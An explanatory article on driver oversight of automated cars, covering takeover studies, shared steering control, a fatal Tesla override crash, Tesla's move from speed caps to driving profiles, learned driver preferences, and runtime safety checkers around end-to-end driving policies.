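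Wang and Zhou also examined a separate set of 749 safety-critical takeovers. They picked these out by signs such as very hard braking or a very short time-to-collision, then watched the videos. In 323 of them, the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead. Time-to-collision fell below two seconds in 40% of those, and 17% of the drivers braked harder than 5 m/s².

In 97 of the 323 cases, the vehicle ahead was plainly visible in the video, but the car's recorded data omitted it, registered it late, or didn't match the video. These may be silent failures, although the recordings don't show the cause. In these cases, the driver saw what the system had apparently missed and took over. Because the collection contains only takeovers, it can't show how often drivers failed to notice such a problem and act on it.

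Wang and Zhou also examined what prompts drivers to take over. They fitted a model to how people braked after taking over, then used it to estimate how a human would have driven in the seconds before. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing faster, relative to the gap, than the model predicted a human would. This fits the idea that supervisors compare the car's driving with their own, though the comparison only slightly improved predictions of when drivers would take over.

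The danger often continues after the switch, so Wang and Zhou recommend that engineers look at whether collision-avoidance systems should give extra help in those seconds. Some cars already add braking force when the driver presses the pedal too weakly to avoid a crash, which gives the driver more stopping power without taking away authority.

### Trading the wheel or sharing it

Steering control can be either traded or shared, a choice that braking mostly doesn't offer. Under traded control, either the driver or the automation steers, and the driver can switch control with a firm enough input. Under haptic shared control, both apply force to the wheel at the same time, so the driver can feel which way the automation is steering and push against it.

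*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in a driving simulator at Delft University of Technology. Twenty-four people wore a virtual reality headset and held a steering wheel that could push back. Their car overtook slower traffic on a two-lane road with oncoming vehicles, at a fixed 50 kilometres an hour that they could not change.

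In the traded mode, the automation released the wheel when the driver's turning force passed 0.2 newton metres, roughly the effect of a 100-gram weight hanging from the side of the wheel. It began to resume steering once the force had stayed below that level for more than a second. Each person completed four drives in each mode. During every drive, the automation at some point steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, as if it had failed to detect the rider.

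People reacted much faster with shared control, by about 1.3 standard deviations. They also kept further from a collision, but only by about a third of a standard deviation.

Part of the gap in reaction times may come from how the team measured them. With shared control, the team counted a reaction from the moment the driver's force opposed the automation's. A driver who is holding the wheel straight opposes the automation as soon as it turns, perhaps before noticing the motorcyclist. That resistance is useful, but it doesn't show that the driver understood the danger sooner.

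After each drive, participants rated statements such as "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle". The statements were based on a theory of meaningful human control, which concerns whether a system responds to people's reasons and whether someone is answerable for what it does. Slower reactions were associated with a stronger feeling of control, the opposite of what the team expected.

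George and colleagues suggest this happens because someone who reacts late has to make a larger correction, which feels more like being in charge. Another possible reason is that people who feel in control relax and react late, but that doesn't fit the finding that shared control produced both faster reactions and higher ratings for control. They found no detectable link between felt control and how close the car came to hitting the motorcyclist. Asking drivers whether they feel in control therefore can't show a manufacturer that they are able to override a car in time.

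In other answers, participants said they felt more in control when they could easily override the automation, and some felt that control was being taken away when the wheel pushed against them. The more the automation's force on the wheel conflicted with the driver's, the less people felt that the car understood them. The automation followed a fixed path regardless of what the driver wanted, so careful tuning of a steering wheel can make a car seem more responsive to its driver than it is.

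Some participants also said that gentle forces made the automation's intentions easier to understand. A driver can feel the wheel start to turn without looking at a screen.

The experiment doesn't show how well shared control works after months without an error. The researchers had warned participants about false detections, and failures came about once every 100 seconds of automated driving. Participants were aged 23 to 36 and came from the university community. George and colleagues treat the results as preliminary.

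### When the driver's input does the harm

Giving the driver's input priority assumes that the driver is safer than the system, which was apparently false in a fatal crash in Katy, Texas, on 19 June 2026. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) released preliminary findings in July. According to its *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver of a Tesla Model 3 engaged Full Self-Driving, then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%.

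The street had a speed limit of 30 miles an hour and ended at a junction where all traffic had to turn right. The car went straight on at more than 70 miles an hour and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and its preliminary findings do not establish whether the software was still steering.

It is also unclear why the driver pressed the pedal. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reports that he told police he had passed out, and that his phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough". Tesla's head of AI wrote that the accelerator was still down after the impact, which could be true whether the driver was unconscious, had panicked or had pressed it deliberately. Police arrested him on a manslaughter charge, and the victim's family sued him and Tesla for negligence, according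 to ABC News' *Texas man charged with manslaughter in Tesla crash that killed a woman* (2026).

If the driver had passed out, he couldn't drive but still had complete authority over the car, which responded to the weight of his foot on the pedal. If he pressed the pedal deliberately, he overrode the system recklessly. In both cases, letting the system drive would probably have been safer, since it had been set up to drive along that street and make the turn.

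An ordinary car would also have accelerated, but a car with a supervised system has a camera pointed at the driver, information about the speed limit and a planned path for the next few seconds. It could use these to treat a fully pressed accelerator on a residential street as a probable mistake.

The main argument against a limit is that overrides are for when the software is wrong. A driver may need full acceleration to get off a railway crossing where the car has stopped, or to avoid a lorry approaching fast from behind after the car has braked needlessly. Software that has misread the scene badly enough to cause such a danger may also misjudge the driver's attempt to escape it. Speed limits are also an unreliable guide, because Tesla's system sometimes applies a lower limit outside the hours when it is in force.

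A limit could also make drivers less willing to rely on their controls. Participants in the Delft study disliked a steering wheel that resisted them, and a pedal that sometimes doesn't respond might be worse, because the driver would discover this in an emergency. But the study measured feelings about steering, and a limit that drivers dislike could still save lives.

These objections are strongest against limiting the brake or the wheel. Pressing the brake by mistake can cause a rear-end collision, but it reduces the car's energy in a crash. Fully pressing the accelerator increases that energy, and a car at 70 miles an hour has more than five times the kinetic energy it has at 30. So there is a reasonable case for always giving the brake priority while placing some conditions on the accelerator.

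One possible condition would apply only while the system is engaged and the car is already well above the posted limit. The car would stop gaining speed until the driver lifted their foot off the accelerator and pressed it again. A driver who is awake could do this in about a second, but an unconscious driver couldn't. A driver could still accelerate fully away from a railway crossing, because the car would start from a standstill. The condition wouldn't stop someone who is determined to speed, and a driver who has mistaken the accelerator for the brake might well press it a second time.

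Whether such a condition would prevent more harm than it caused depends on how often drivers floor the accelerator by mistake and how often they do it to escape danger. One crash can't show how often either happens. Tesla could begin to count both, since its cars record pedal position.

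## Speed caps, driving profiles and learned preferences

Drivers would need the pedals less often if they could tell the car beforehand how fast to go. The simplest way is a speed cap, which works outside the network. The policy proposes a speed, ordinary code compares it with the driver's maximum, and the car drives at the lower of the two:

Speed driven = min(policy's speed, cap)

A driving profile can instead work inside the network, which receives the chosen style as an input alongside the camera images. The policy then computes π(s, c) rather than π(s), where c is a style such as Chill or Hurry. In training, developers pair each value of c with recordings or rewards that suit that style. How the car drives in Hurry on a particular street depends on what the network has learned, so nobody can look it up.

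Software learns a driver's preferences by recording when the driver brakes, presses the accelerator or steers away. It estimates what the driver would have liked and adjusts later drives to match, without the driver choosing a setting.

### A 25 mph street in fog

Suppose a driver turns into a street with a 25 mph limit, in fog that hides everything more than 20 metres ahead. The road is wet, so the car can brake at only 5 m/s², and the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. Stopping from 25 mph takes 29 metres, which is further than the driver can see. Stopping from 15 mph takes about 15 metres, so the driver wants the car to go 15 mph.

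With a cap of 15 mph, the driver knows that the car won't go faster, whether or not the policy responds to the fog. The driver still can't tell whether the car will brake for a pedestrian. But if it doesn't, the driver has room to stop, and the car has 36% of the kinetic energy it would have at 25 mph.

A cap of 15 mph also holds if the car misreads a speed limit. In a forum thread started by browncowboy, a Cybertruck owner in Utah, another owner complained that the car treated a 25 mph neighbourhood as a 30 or 45 mph zone. An offset, which caps speed at a percentage above the detected limit, would not help much. With an offset of zero, the car could still drive at 25 mph in the fog, or at 45 mph if it had misread the limit.

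A profile gives the driver a rougher idea of how fast the car will go. Tesla's slowest profile, Sloth, keeps the car under the speed limit, so the driver can expect less than 25 mph if the car has the limit right, but that could be 24 mph or 14 mph. The policy may well slow down for the fog on its own. One owner in the same thread described a Tesla that stayed at 60 mph in a downpour and would not go faster when the driver pressed the accelerator. But the driver in the fog can't count on the car slowing down, and has to wait and see what it does.

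A learned preference is even harder to predict. Suppose the car normally does 24 mph on this street, and on ten clear mornings the driver pushes it up to 29 to keep pace with the neighbours. If the software moves its estimate of the preferred speed a fifth of the way towards the driver's speed each time, the estimate after ten corrections is 29 − 5 × 0.8¹⁰, or about 28.5 mph. On the foggy morning, the car's speed depends on whether the software has learned "faster on this street" or "faster on this street in clear weather". The driver can't see which one it has learned, and may not remember the corrections.

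### How Tesla replaced the cap with profiles

Tesla used to offer a speed cap and a driving profile as separate settings. According to the Model S manual online in April 2025, drivers could set a Max Speed Offset, the percentage by which the car could exceed the detected speed limit to keep up with traffic. Rolling the right scroll wheel raised or lowered the maximum speed during a drive, and tilting it changed the profile between Chill, Standard and Hurry. The profile determined how urgently the car drove within that maximum, so a driver could choose Hurry and still hold the car to 25.

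The cap had not always been firm, and Tesla had for some time been moving the choice of speed from the driver to the software. Not a Tesla App's *Tesla FSD Beta v12 Adds New Automatic Speed Setting* reports that version 11.4.7 gained the ability to override the driver's maximum. Version 12 then added an option that let the software choose a speed to suit the car's surroundings.

Version 14 completed the change in October 2025. The scroll wheel now steps through five profiles, and Tesla's current American manual defines them as follows:

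- Sloth drives under the speed limit.
- Chill uses slower lanes and makes few lane changes.
- Standard drives at "normal speed" and adjusts to the flow of traffic.
- Hurry drives faster and changes lanes more often.
- Mad Max drives faster than Hurry, with frequent lane changes.

Besides the profile, the system uses posted limits, navigation data, surrounding traffic and records from other Teslas. Sloth is the only profile whose definition mentions the speed limit, and it is now the default. Tesla North's *Tesla Is Making FSD Drive Slower on Purpose for New Owners* (2026) welcomed the change because many first-time users are alarmed when the car exceeds the limit soon after they turn the system on.

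Two drivers published the speeds they saw. *Tesla's FSD no longer lets drivers set their own speed* describes the technology columnist Larry Magid's test of version 14.1.4, which included a drive past a school with no children present. Electrek's *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' got me a speeding ticket* describes how police in Quebec stopped the editor of a car news site. The last column of the table shows the speed that a cap of 10% over the limit would have allowed.

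| Road | Profile | Limit | Speed driven | Over the limit | Maximum with a 10% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School zone (Magid) | Standard | 20 mph | 30 mph | 50% | 22 mph |
| Motorway (Magid) | Standard | 65 mph | about 70 mph | 8% | 71.5 mph |
| Open motorway (Magid) | Hurry | 65 mph | 75 mph | 15% | 71.5 mph |
| Quebec road (Electrek) | Standard | 50 km/h | 78 km/h | 56% | 55 km/h |

Cars on the same setting, Standard, exceeded the limit by 8% to 56%. Misreading the sign doesn't explain the speeding in the school zone, because the car's screen showed the correct limit of 20. These are only a few drives, and people are more likely to write about a car that speeds than one that stays within the limit. But they show that drivers can infer little about a car's speed from the name "Standard".

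Drivers still have some numerical controls. Browncowboy found that owners can still set a maximum speed for the self-driving system, but it can't be lower than 50 mph, and the car must be in Park to change it. Autosteer, Tesla's simpler steering assistant, still lets the driver set an offset from the speed limit, but the driver has to put the car in Park to switch to it from the self-driving system.

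### Tesla's case against the cap

In October 2024, a year before version 14, Tesla engineer Phil Duan explained the thinking in a post on X, which Magid quotes. He called set speed "a legacy concept from cruise control" and wrote that with Full Self-Driving, "almost all user inputs are considered errors". In his description, the user gives a destination and a driving style, and the car chooses the appropriate speed. After Tesla removed the maximum speed setting, he posted, "Turns out max speed was still too complicated, so we deleted it altogether."

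Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, confirmed in August 2026 that the company had no plans to restore the control. Replying on X to a well-known tester who hoped it would never return, he wrote, "Max speed control is an anti pattern", according to EVANNEX's *Tesla Just Confirmed Max Speed Control Is Not Coming Back to FSD*. In software, an anti-pattern is a common solution that seems helpful but causes more problems than it solves. He added that Tesla was working on learning users' implied preferences.

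Duan's remark makes some sense as an engineering target, though it sounds dismissive of drivers. If a driver has to turn the speed down, the car has probably chosen the wrong speed, and a dial lets the developer leave that fault unfixed. A robotaxi will also have nobody to turn the dial. But some inputs give the car information it can't get by itself, such as that a passenger feels sick or that the driver already has points on their licence, rather than correcting a mistake. Duan partly concedes this by making an exception for driving style.

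Elluswamy's short post didn't explain what trouble a cap causes. The best argument for his view is that the right speed changes from second to second, with a parked van, a cyclist or a gap in traffic, so no single number is always right. But a cap never stops the policy from slowing down, so it causes trouble only when the right speed is above the cap.

That can happen on a slip road if a driver sets a cap of 35 mph in town, forgets it, and lets the car join a motorway 30 metres ahead of a lorry doing 65 mph. If the lorry driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the gap shrinks to 10 metres before the lorry begins to slow. To avoid a collision, the lorry must then brake at about 9 m/s², which is roughly the limit for a car on a dry road and more than most lorries can manage. With a cap of 50 mph, it would need to brake at only 1.1 m/s². A cap therefore becomes dangerous, rather than just a nuisance,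 when it is far below the speed of traffic.

A cap can also put the car in a situation the policy didn't plan for. Suppose the policy pulls out to overtake a lorry doing 45 mph on a two-lane road, planning to pass at 55. If the car must gain 60 metres on the lorry, it will spend about 13 seconds in the oncoming lane. A cap of 50 halves the difference in speed and doubles the time to about 27 seconds. The policy can revise its plan and drop back, but human drivers seldom pull out to overtake and then hold their speed down, so recordings of them contain few examples to learn from. This is a known problem in imitation learning, called covariate shift.

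Both problems have fairly simple remedies. Developers can give the network the cap as an input, as well as enforcing it outside, and train the network with many different caps so that it doesn't begin an overtake it can't complete. The outside check then rarely has to intervene. The car can prompt the driver about a low cap before it joins a motorway. A driver who briefly needs more speed can press the accelerator, which was possible with the cap in place according to Tesla's earlier manual. An owner in browncowboy's thread thought a low cap dangerous because a car may have to speed up to avoid an accident. The accelerator addresses that concern only if the driver notices the need to speed up.

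Tesla could do much to settle the matter by using its own data to compare how often owners had to intervene while merging or overtaking at different cap settings, which they used for years. Without that comparison, the slip-road example shows that a badly chosen cap can be dangerous, but not that removing all caps left drivers better off.

### What owners lost

IT之家's *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026) reports that the profiles can behave quite differently from one update to the next, which is owners' most persuasive complaint. Some owners found Standard too fast, while others found that even Mad Max sometimes drove below the limit. In browncowboy's thread, one owner recalled that Hurry used to drive 10 mph over the limit and Standard 5, but after version 14.2.2.2 the owner had to keep pressing the accelerator in Hurry just to exceed the limit.

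A 25 mph speed cap means the same thing in every version of the software, so it is one of the few things about an end-to-end car that an owner needs to learn only once. How the car drives in the "Standard" profile depends on the network and can change when the network is updated.

Profiles also combine behaviours that drivers may want to choose separately. Someone who wants to keep to the limit but pass a slow lorry promptly has no suitable profile, because the profiles that change lanes readily also drive faster. In a complaint filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2025), the owner of a new Model Y called version 14.1.3 unsafe for the average driver without the offset, because the Standard profile often sped on highways and changed lanes aggressively to pass slower cars. An early "assertive" profile also rolled through stop signs, a behaviour Tesla removed because of NHTSA, according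 to Not Tesla App's *Tesla FSD Beta*.

The driver of a supervised car is still responsible for its speed "at all times", in the words of the earlier manual. The Electrek editor accepts this and argues that the driver therefore needs a way to set the speed. He would have allowed 15 km/h over the limit, which would have kept the car to 65 km/h on the road where it reached 78 km/h.

The driver can always brake, but braking ends the automation, even for a driver who only wanted to go a little slower. As a result, the editor uses the system less on ordinary roads, and IT之家 describes unsuitable speed as a common reason for takeovers. Those takeovers also make intervention records harder to interpret, since some drivers brake to avoid danger and others to avoid a fine.

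### Europe and other makers still use a number

European Teslas don't have the five profiles. According to Claims Journal (2026), they offer Speed Offset, which lets the driver choose a margin above the limit, and Contextual Max Speed, which adjusts to the flow of traffic. Speed Offset is close to a driver-set maximum, which Tesla calls an anti-pattern in another market.

In Europe, by contrast, critics object that the setting lets drivers go too fast. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) urged the EU in September to reject both functions (*Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules*, 2026). Tesla defends Speed Offset on the grounds that the human driver is ultimately in control, according to InsideEVs. After Germany made a lower limit part of its support for the system, Tesla asked the Dutch vehicle authority to approve a maximum offset of 10% instead of 50%. The authority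 agreed in November, according to Afonso's *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (2026).

The offset will also return to zero each time the car starts, and the other speed functions will be off by default, according to IT之家's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026). The reset partly deals with forgotten settings, since an offset left over from an earlier drive can't surprise the driver, but a driver who always wants the same offset must enter it every time. In America, by contrast, the chosen profile carries over to the next drive.

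Other makers have kept the set speed. General Motors' Super Cruise, which also lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, has long followed a speed the driver chooses, as in ordinary cruise control. This comparison slightly favors the set speed, because Super Cruise works on mapped highways, where one speed may suit the car for many miles. On city streets, the driver would have to change it often unless it served only as a maximum.

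### Telling the car out loud

A driver in fog could also say "no faster than fifteen". Speaking lets the driver keep watching the road, but how far the driver can rely on the instruction depends on which part of the system receives it.

Spoken commands can change ordinary settings. Tesla owners can already turn the use of carpool lanes on or off by voice, according to IT之家's *马斯克：特斯拉FSD将记住驾驶员操作习惯，实现个性化自动驾驶* (2026). A spoken command could also set a speed cap, which would be as dependable as one set by hand. The car would need to repeat or display the number, because "fifteen" and "fifty" sound alike.

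A vision-language-action model could instead take the driver's words directly as text. This would allow requests that no menu covers, such as "my daughter gets carsick, so take the bends gently". But a driver who says "slower, it's foggy" couldn't tell whether the car would do 22 mph or 15. In Nguyen and colleagues' simulations, a sentence about a car ahead made Alpamayo 1.5 plan to slow by less than 1 mph over the next two seconds, assuming steady braking. That sentence replaced the model's own reasoning and wasn't a request from the driver, so a model trained to follow instructions might respond much more strongly.

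The two can work together. A language model could interpret "slower, it's foggy" as a maximum of 15 mph, show the number, and pass it to ordinary code that enforces it. The driver could then correct a misunderstanding before it affected the car's speed. For the carsick daughter, there is no single number to show, so the driver would have to judge from the next few bends whether the car had adjusted its driving.

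### What a correction can teach the car

Tesla intends to replace the speed cap with a system that learns from what drivers do. In July 2026, an owner complained that the car kept leaving the carpool lane for slower traffic. Elon Musk replied that cars would start to remember each person's interventions and adapt to their preferences. EVANNEX, which sells Tesla accessories, describes a system that records every tap on the accelerator and gradually learns the owner's driving style.

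That description is more definite than anything Tesla has announced. 赵 (2026) notes in *特斯拉FSD更懂车主了！马斯克剧透智驾新进展，正个性化学习车主驾驶偏好* that the company hasn't explained the method or confirmed that two people who share a car will have separate preferences. Nedelea's *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* reports that Version 15, which reached early-access users in November, learns from other Tesla drivers' routes at the start and end of trips. Learning from many drivers' routes at one place is different from learning how one driver likes to travel.

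Learning from corrections is attractive because many preferences are hard to put into a menu. For example, some owners like to reverse into a parking space and others don't, and a car would learn which its owner prefers from a few weeks of watching them park, without having to ask. If it guesses wrong, the owner only has to park again.

Speed is harder, because the same press of the brake can mean different things. Suppose the car is approaching a crossing at 25 mph and the driver slows it to 18. The driver may have seen a child behind a van, or may simply like to take crossings slowly. Bayes' rule gives the odds between the two explanations:

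Odds of danger after braking = odds of danger before × (chance of such braking if there is danger ÷ chance of such braking if it is taste)

If drivers brake the same way for both reasons, the fraction is 1 and the braking gives no evidence of the reason. Very hard braking would suggest danger, but a careful driver who notices the child early brakes gently.

The camera images may help explain why the driver braked, since danger is a much more likely reason if the recording shows a child. But if the car's own network had responded properly to the child, the car would probably have slowed down without help. The corrections that matter most for safety therefore tend to come from scenes the network handled badly, which makes it unreliable for working out why the driver braked. A larger model could review the video later, when it wouldn't have to run in real time, but it couldn't detect a child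 whom only the driver had seen.

Comparing drivers also helps to tell faults from preferences. If 400 of 1,000 owners brake at one crossing and few of them brake at similar crossings, something is probably wrong at that crossing. If one owner brakes at every crossing and the others don't, the braking is probably a matter of taste. 赵 suggests that Tesla could find faults this way, using repeated takeovers in similar scenes. This comparison should work well for a badly marked junction that thousands of cars pass, but not for a hazard that one driver meets once.

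Tesla also asks drivers for their reasons, with a menu that appears after each takeover. The answers could distinguish many cases that look the same in pedal data. But some drivers, including several whom Nordhoff and De Winter interviewed, brake because they don't know what the car is about to do, not because they have seen a danger or want to go slower. If the software only learns to slow down in those places, it treats their uncertainty as a preference, when clearer signals from the car might have removed the need to brake.

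Software does harm when it mistakes a safety correction for a personal preference, or the reverse. If it treats a safety correction at a blind crossing as one owner's preference, only that owner's car becomes more careful there. Every car in the fleet slows down if the software treats some people's preference for driving slowly as a safety correction.

A lack of corrections is also ambiguous, because the driver may be content with the speed or may have stopped paying attention. Software that treated it as approval would count a sleeping driver as satisfied. The software could exclude periods when the cabin camera shows inattention, but the Gothenburg drivers who crashed with their eyes on the road would still have counted as satisfied until the last moment.

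As a precaution, the car could learn to slow down more readily than it learns to speed up. After a few corrections towards a lower speed, it could slow down in similar places, while corrections towards a higher speed would apply only below the posted limit and in the weather in which the driver made them. The car might then drive too slowly, and its owner would have to press the accelerator more often. The car could also keep to a maximum set by the driver, since it can easily take the lower of that cap and the learned speed. In the fog, the car that had learned to drive at 28.5 mph would then be limited to 15 mph.

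## Safety limits placed around a learned policy

Ordinary code can limit how hard a policy brakes and steers and how close it gets to other cars, much as it enforces a driver's speed cap. Engineers add such limits because nobody can yet prove that a large driving network is safe on its own.

Road testing can't prove that a learned policy is safe either. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, estimate that human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours, and assume that society will want machines to be a thousand times safer. Confirming such a rate would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and the testing would have to start again after any change to the planning software. Mathematical methods can prove some properties of small networks, but Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*,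 note that these methods don't scale to the large networks in modern cars.

Engineers can, however, prove things about a network combined with simpler software.

### Propose, check, fall back

The usual design is the Simplex architecture, pioneered by the computer scientist Lui Sha. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to let engineers test new, complex controllers safely on critical systems. In a car it works like this:

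1. The policy proposes a path or a command.
2. A checker, which is a runtime monitor that can replace the policy's output, tests the proposal against written rules, such as a minimum gap to the car ahead.
3. If the proposal passes, the car carries it out unchanged.
4. If it fails, a simpler controller takes over, often just by braking.
5. The policy regains control once its proposals pass again.

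The safety proof needs three conditions. The checker must never accept an unsafe action. The fallback must always have a safe action, and that action must leave the car in a position where the fallback has another. The car must also start in a position where the fallback has a safe action. Every action the car takes is then either a proposal that passed the check or a safe action from the fallback.

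The proof makes no assumption about the network, so it would hold even if the network produced random numbers, although the car would then make little progress.

The second condition is hard to meet because the checker has to step in while the fallback can still prevent a collision. Simple fallbacks are easier to analyse but can handle fewer situations, so the checker has to switch to them early. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), a Simplex controller stayed within 0.9 metres of its path, as intended. But its average speed fell, and the fallback stayed in control for more than 12 seconds, partly because the simple steering method could guarantee safety in only a limited range of positions.

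### How far behind the next car

Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, wrote a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The rules express five common-sense principles mathematically: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, be careful where you can't see far, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

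The first principle becomes a minimum following distance:

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. The symbols are:

- v_r is the speed of the car behind, and v_f the speed of the car ahead.
- ρ is the response time of the car behind.
- a is the most that the car behind might accelerate during that time.
- b_min is the least braking that the car behind will then apply.
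- b_max is the hardest braking expected of the car ahead.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s², b_min is 4 m/s² and b_max is 8 m/s².

1. During the response time, the car behind covers 10.25 metres and speeds up to 21 m/s.
2. It then needs 21²/8, or about 55.1 metres, to stop.
3. The car ahead stops in 20²/16, or 25 metres.
4. The minimum gap is therefore 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres, which is two seconds of driving.

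The proof that this distance prevents rear-end collisions starts with a safe gap, when the cars can't be touching. When the gap becomes too short, the car behind has ρ seconds to respond and must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The formula leaves just enough room for this even if the car ahead brakes at b_max. A stopped car may not set off until the gap is safe, and then the same argument applies again.

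*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a proof of this part of RSS in KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems. That makes a mistake in the algebra very unlikely, but it doesn't show that the assumptions hold on a particular road. They are:

- The car has detected the vehicle ahead and correctly measured the gap and both speeds.
- The vehicle ahead won't brake harder than b_max or reverse.
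- The car behind can brake at b_min on this road surface.
- It responds within ρ seconds and doesn't accelerate by more than a in the meantime.
- The gap is safe to begin with.

Detection matters most because if the sensors miss a stopped lorry, there is no gap to put into the formula, and the rule lets the car drive on at full speed. The other assumptions can fail more gradually. For example, if the car ahead brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, a car following at exactly the minimum distance could hit it at about 23 kilometres an hour.

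Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for a car that never causes a crash and can make up for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. They don't promise that it will never be in a crash, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway can't prevent them from hitting it.

The required gap depends heavily on the chosen values:

| Assumption changed | Minimum gap at 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| None | 40 m |
| The car behind will brake at 6 m/s² or more | 22 m |
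| The car behind can manage only 3 m/s² | 59 m |
| The car ahead could stop instantly | 65 m |

Cautious values make the assumptions more likely to hold, but they make the car hard to use in traffic. A policy trained on drivers who leave a one-second gap would constantly break the 40-metre rule, so the checker would keep slowing the car and other drivers would move into the space. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, since these determine what a driver may reasonably assume about others.

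### Detecting what the network missed

A checker that takes its list of obstacles from the driving network will miss whatever the network misses. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues therefore use a separate detector, which groups the points from a laser scanner by simple geometry. It is certain to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the scanner and the detector's settings. With made-up values of k = 0.01 and b = 0.2 metres, it would always detect an obstacle 70 centimetres tall at 50 metres. A car that responds in half a second and brakes at 5 m/s² can stop within that distance from 20 m/s, so that is its provably safe speed for obstacles of this height. For an obstacle 40 centimetres tall, the distance falls to 20 metres and the safe speed to about 12 m/s.

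This guarantee assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are stationary or moving away. It doesn't cover a pedestrian stepping off the kerb.

The team tested the checker in the CARLA simulator by placing it around TransFuser++, an end-to-end policy. To imitate a missed detection, they recorded the policy's commands on a clear road and replayed them with an obstacle present. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the car hit it in all ten runs without the checker and never hit it with the checker.

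When the obstacle was in the next lane, the car could safely drive past. The policy alone finished the route every time, but with the checker it finished only once in ten runs, because the checker braked unnecessarily. This result may overstate the problem, because each run ended when the car stopped, whereas a real car might have been able to set off again.

The researchers then let the checker use the network's estimate of the lane boundaries. It could now ease off the accelerator for obstacles in the next lane instead of braking hard, and the car finished seven runs out of ten. Safety standards normally forbid a checker from relying on such unverified output. The team proved that the original guarantee still holds if the lane estimate is correct whenever the obstacle detection fails. But an end-to-end network may not meet that condition, because both outputs may depend on the same internal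 layers, and a fault there could corrupt both.

Another remedy is to give the planner the missed obstacle as a constraint and have it plan again. In a different simulator, with a planner that accepts such constraints, the car finished 29 of 39 runs. The team couldn't try this with TransFuser++, because its end-to-end design has no input for them.

### What checkers prevent and what they cost

Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, put a checker around a newer end-to-end policy, TFv6, without retraining it. Five rules cover obstacles on the planned path, speed limits, red lights, pedestrians and sharp steering at speed. Each rule computes a limit on the accelerator, brake or steering. If the policy's command breaks a limit, the checker replaces it with the nearest command that doesn't. The obstacle rule uses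 a stopping distance similar to the one in RSS.

The test used 100 pairs of short simulated routes. Both routes in a pair contain the same hazard, but one uses familiar objects and the other unfamiliar ones.

| | Familiar, policy alone | Familiar, with checker | Unfamiliar, policy alone | Unfamiliar, with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routes completed cleanly | 93.3% | 92.3% | 70.7% | 81.3% |
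| Driving score | 90.2 | 86.7 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

Collisions with pedestrians fell from 6.3% of routes to 3.0%, and collisions with other vehicles from 4.7% to 3.3%. But the share of routes with a penalty for driving too slowly rose from 72.3% to 92.0%, and more runs timed out. Scores fell on familiar routes, where the policy already drove well, and that drop is a rough measure of needless intervention.

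The remaining collisions show how much the checker depends on perception. It uses the network's detections, but also radar to find solid objects the network doesn't recognise. In one case, the policy accelerated towards a painted wall it had mistaken for open road, and the checker stopped the car.

The checker also can't find a better route. When the policy planned a path into the oncoming lane, the checker could only stop the car, which is safe only if it stops in a safe place. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a system that looks for an alternative path and verifies it before use. If no path passes, the system brakes, but without the assurance that a verified path provides.

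Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Argus*, built a fallback that can steer around obstacles as well as brake. Their checker predicts how the car and everything around it will move over the next three seconds, and looks for overlaps. It also steps in when the car is about to run a stop signal or has stalled. On one set of 220 hazardous routes, the system cut collisions for UniAD, an end-to-end policy, from 10.7 to 4.9 per kilometre.

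The team also measured false interventions, counting a takeover as necessary only if it came within three seconds before a violation, such as a collision. Across three end-to-end policies, 64% of takeovers counted as necessary, and a takeover preceded 94% of violations. The definition may be a little strict, since a sensible takeover four seconds before a crash would count as unnecessary.

Even with perfect information about the scene from the simulator, 31% of takeovers were still needless and UniAD still had 3.9 collisions per kilometre. Wang and colleagues' formal guarantee for Argus requires accurate models of how vehicles move as well as accurate perception, and a car that detects everyone around it still can't be sure what they will do next.

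The checker can wait for several warnings before it acts. The team tried different settings with UniAD on ten routes:

| Warnings needed for a takeover | Takeovers that were necessary | Violations preceded by a takeover | Routes completed without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 30% | 100% | 30% |
| 3 of the last 5 | 50% | 100% | 40% |
| 4 of the last 5 | 67% | 100% | 60% |
| 5 of the last 5 | 57% | 67% | 20% |
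| 8 of the last 10 | 60% | 50% | 20% |

Waiting for four warnings removed many false alarms without missing any violations. Waiting for more made the system miss at least a third of the violations. Ten routes are too few to settle the best number of warnings, but there is clearly a trade-off between false alarms and missed violations.

These policies crashed far more often than any car on sale, which makes the checker's record look better. Suppose a good policy makes one dangerous error in 10,000 miles and its checker intervenes needlessly once in 1,000. Even if the checker caught every error, ten of every eleven interventions would be needless. As a policy improves, a growing share of interventions will be needless unless the checker improves too.

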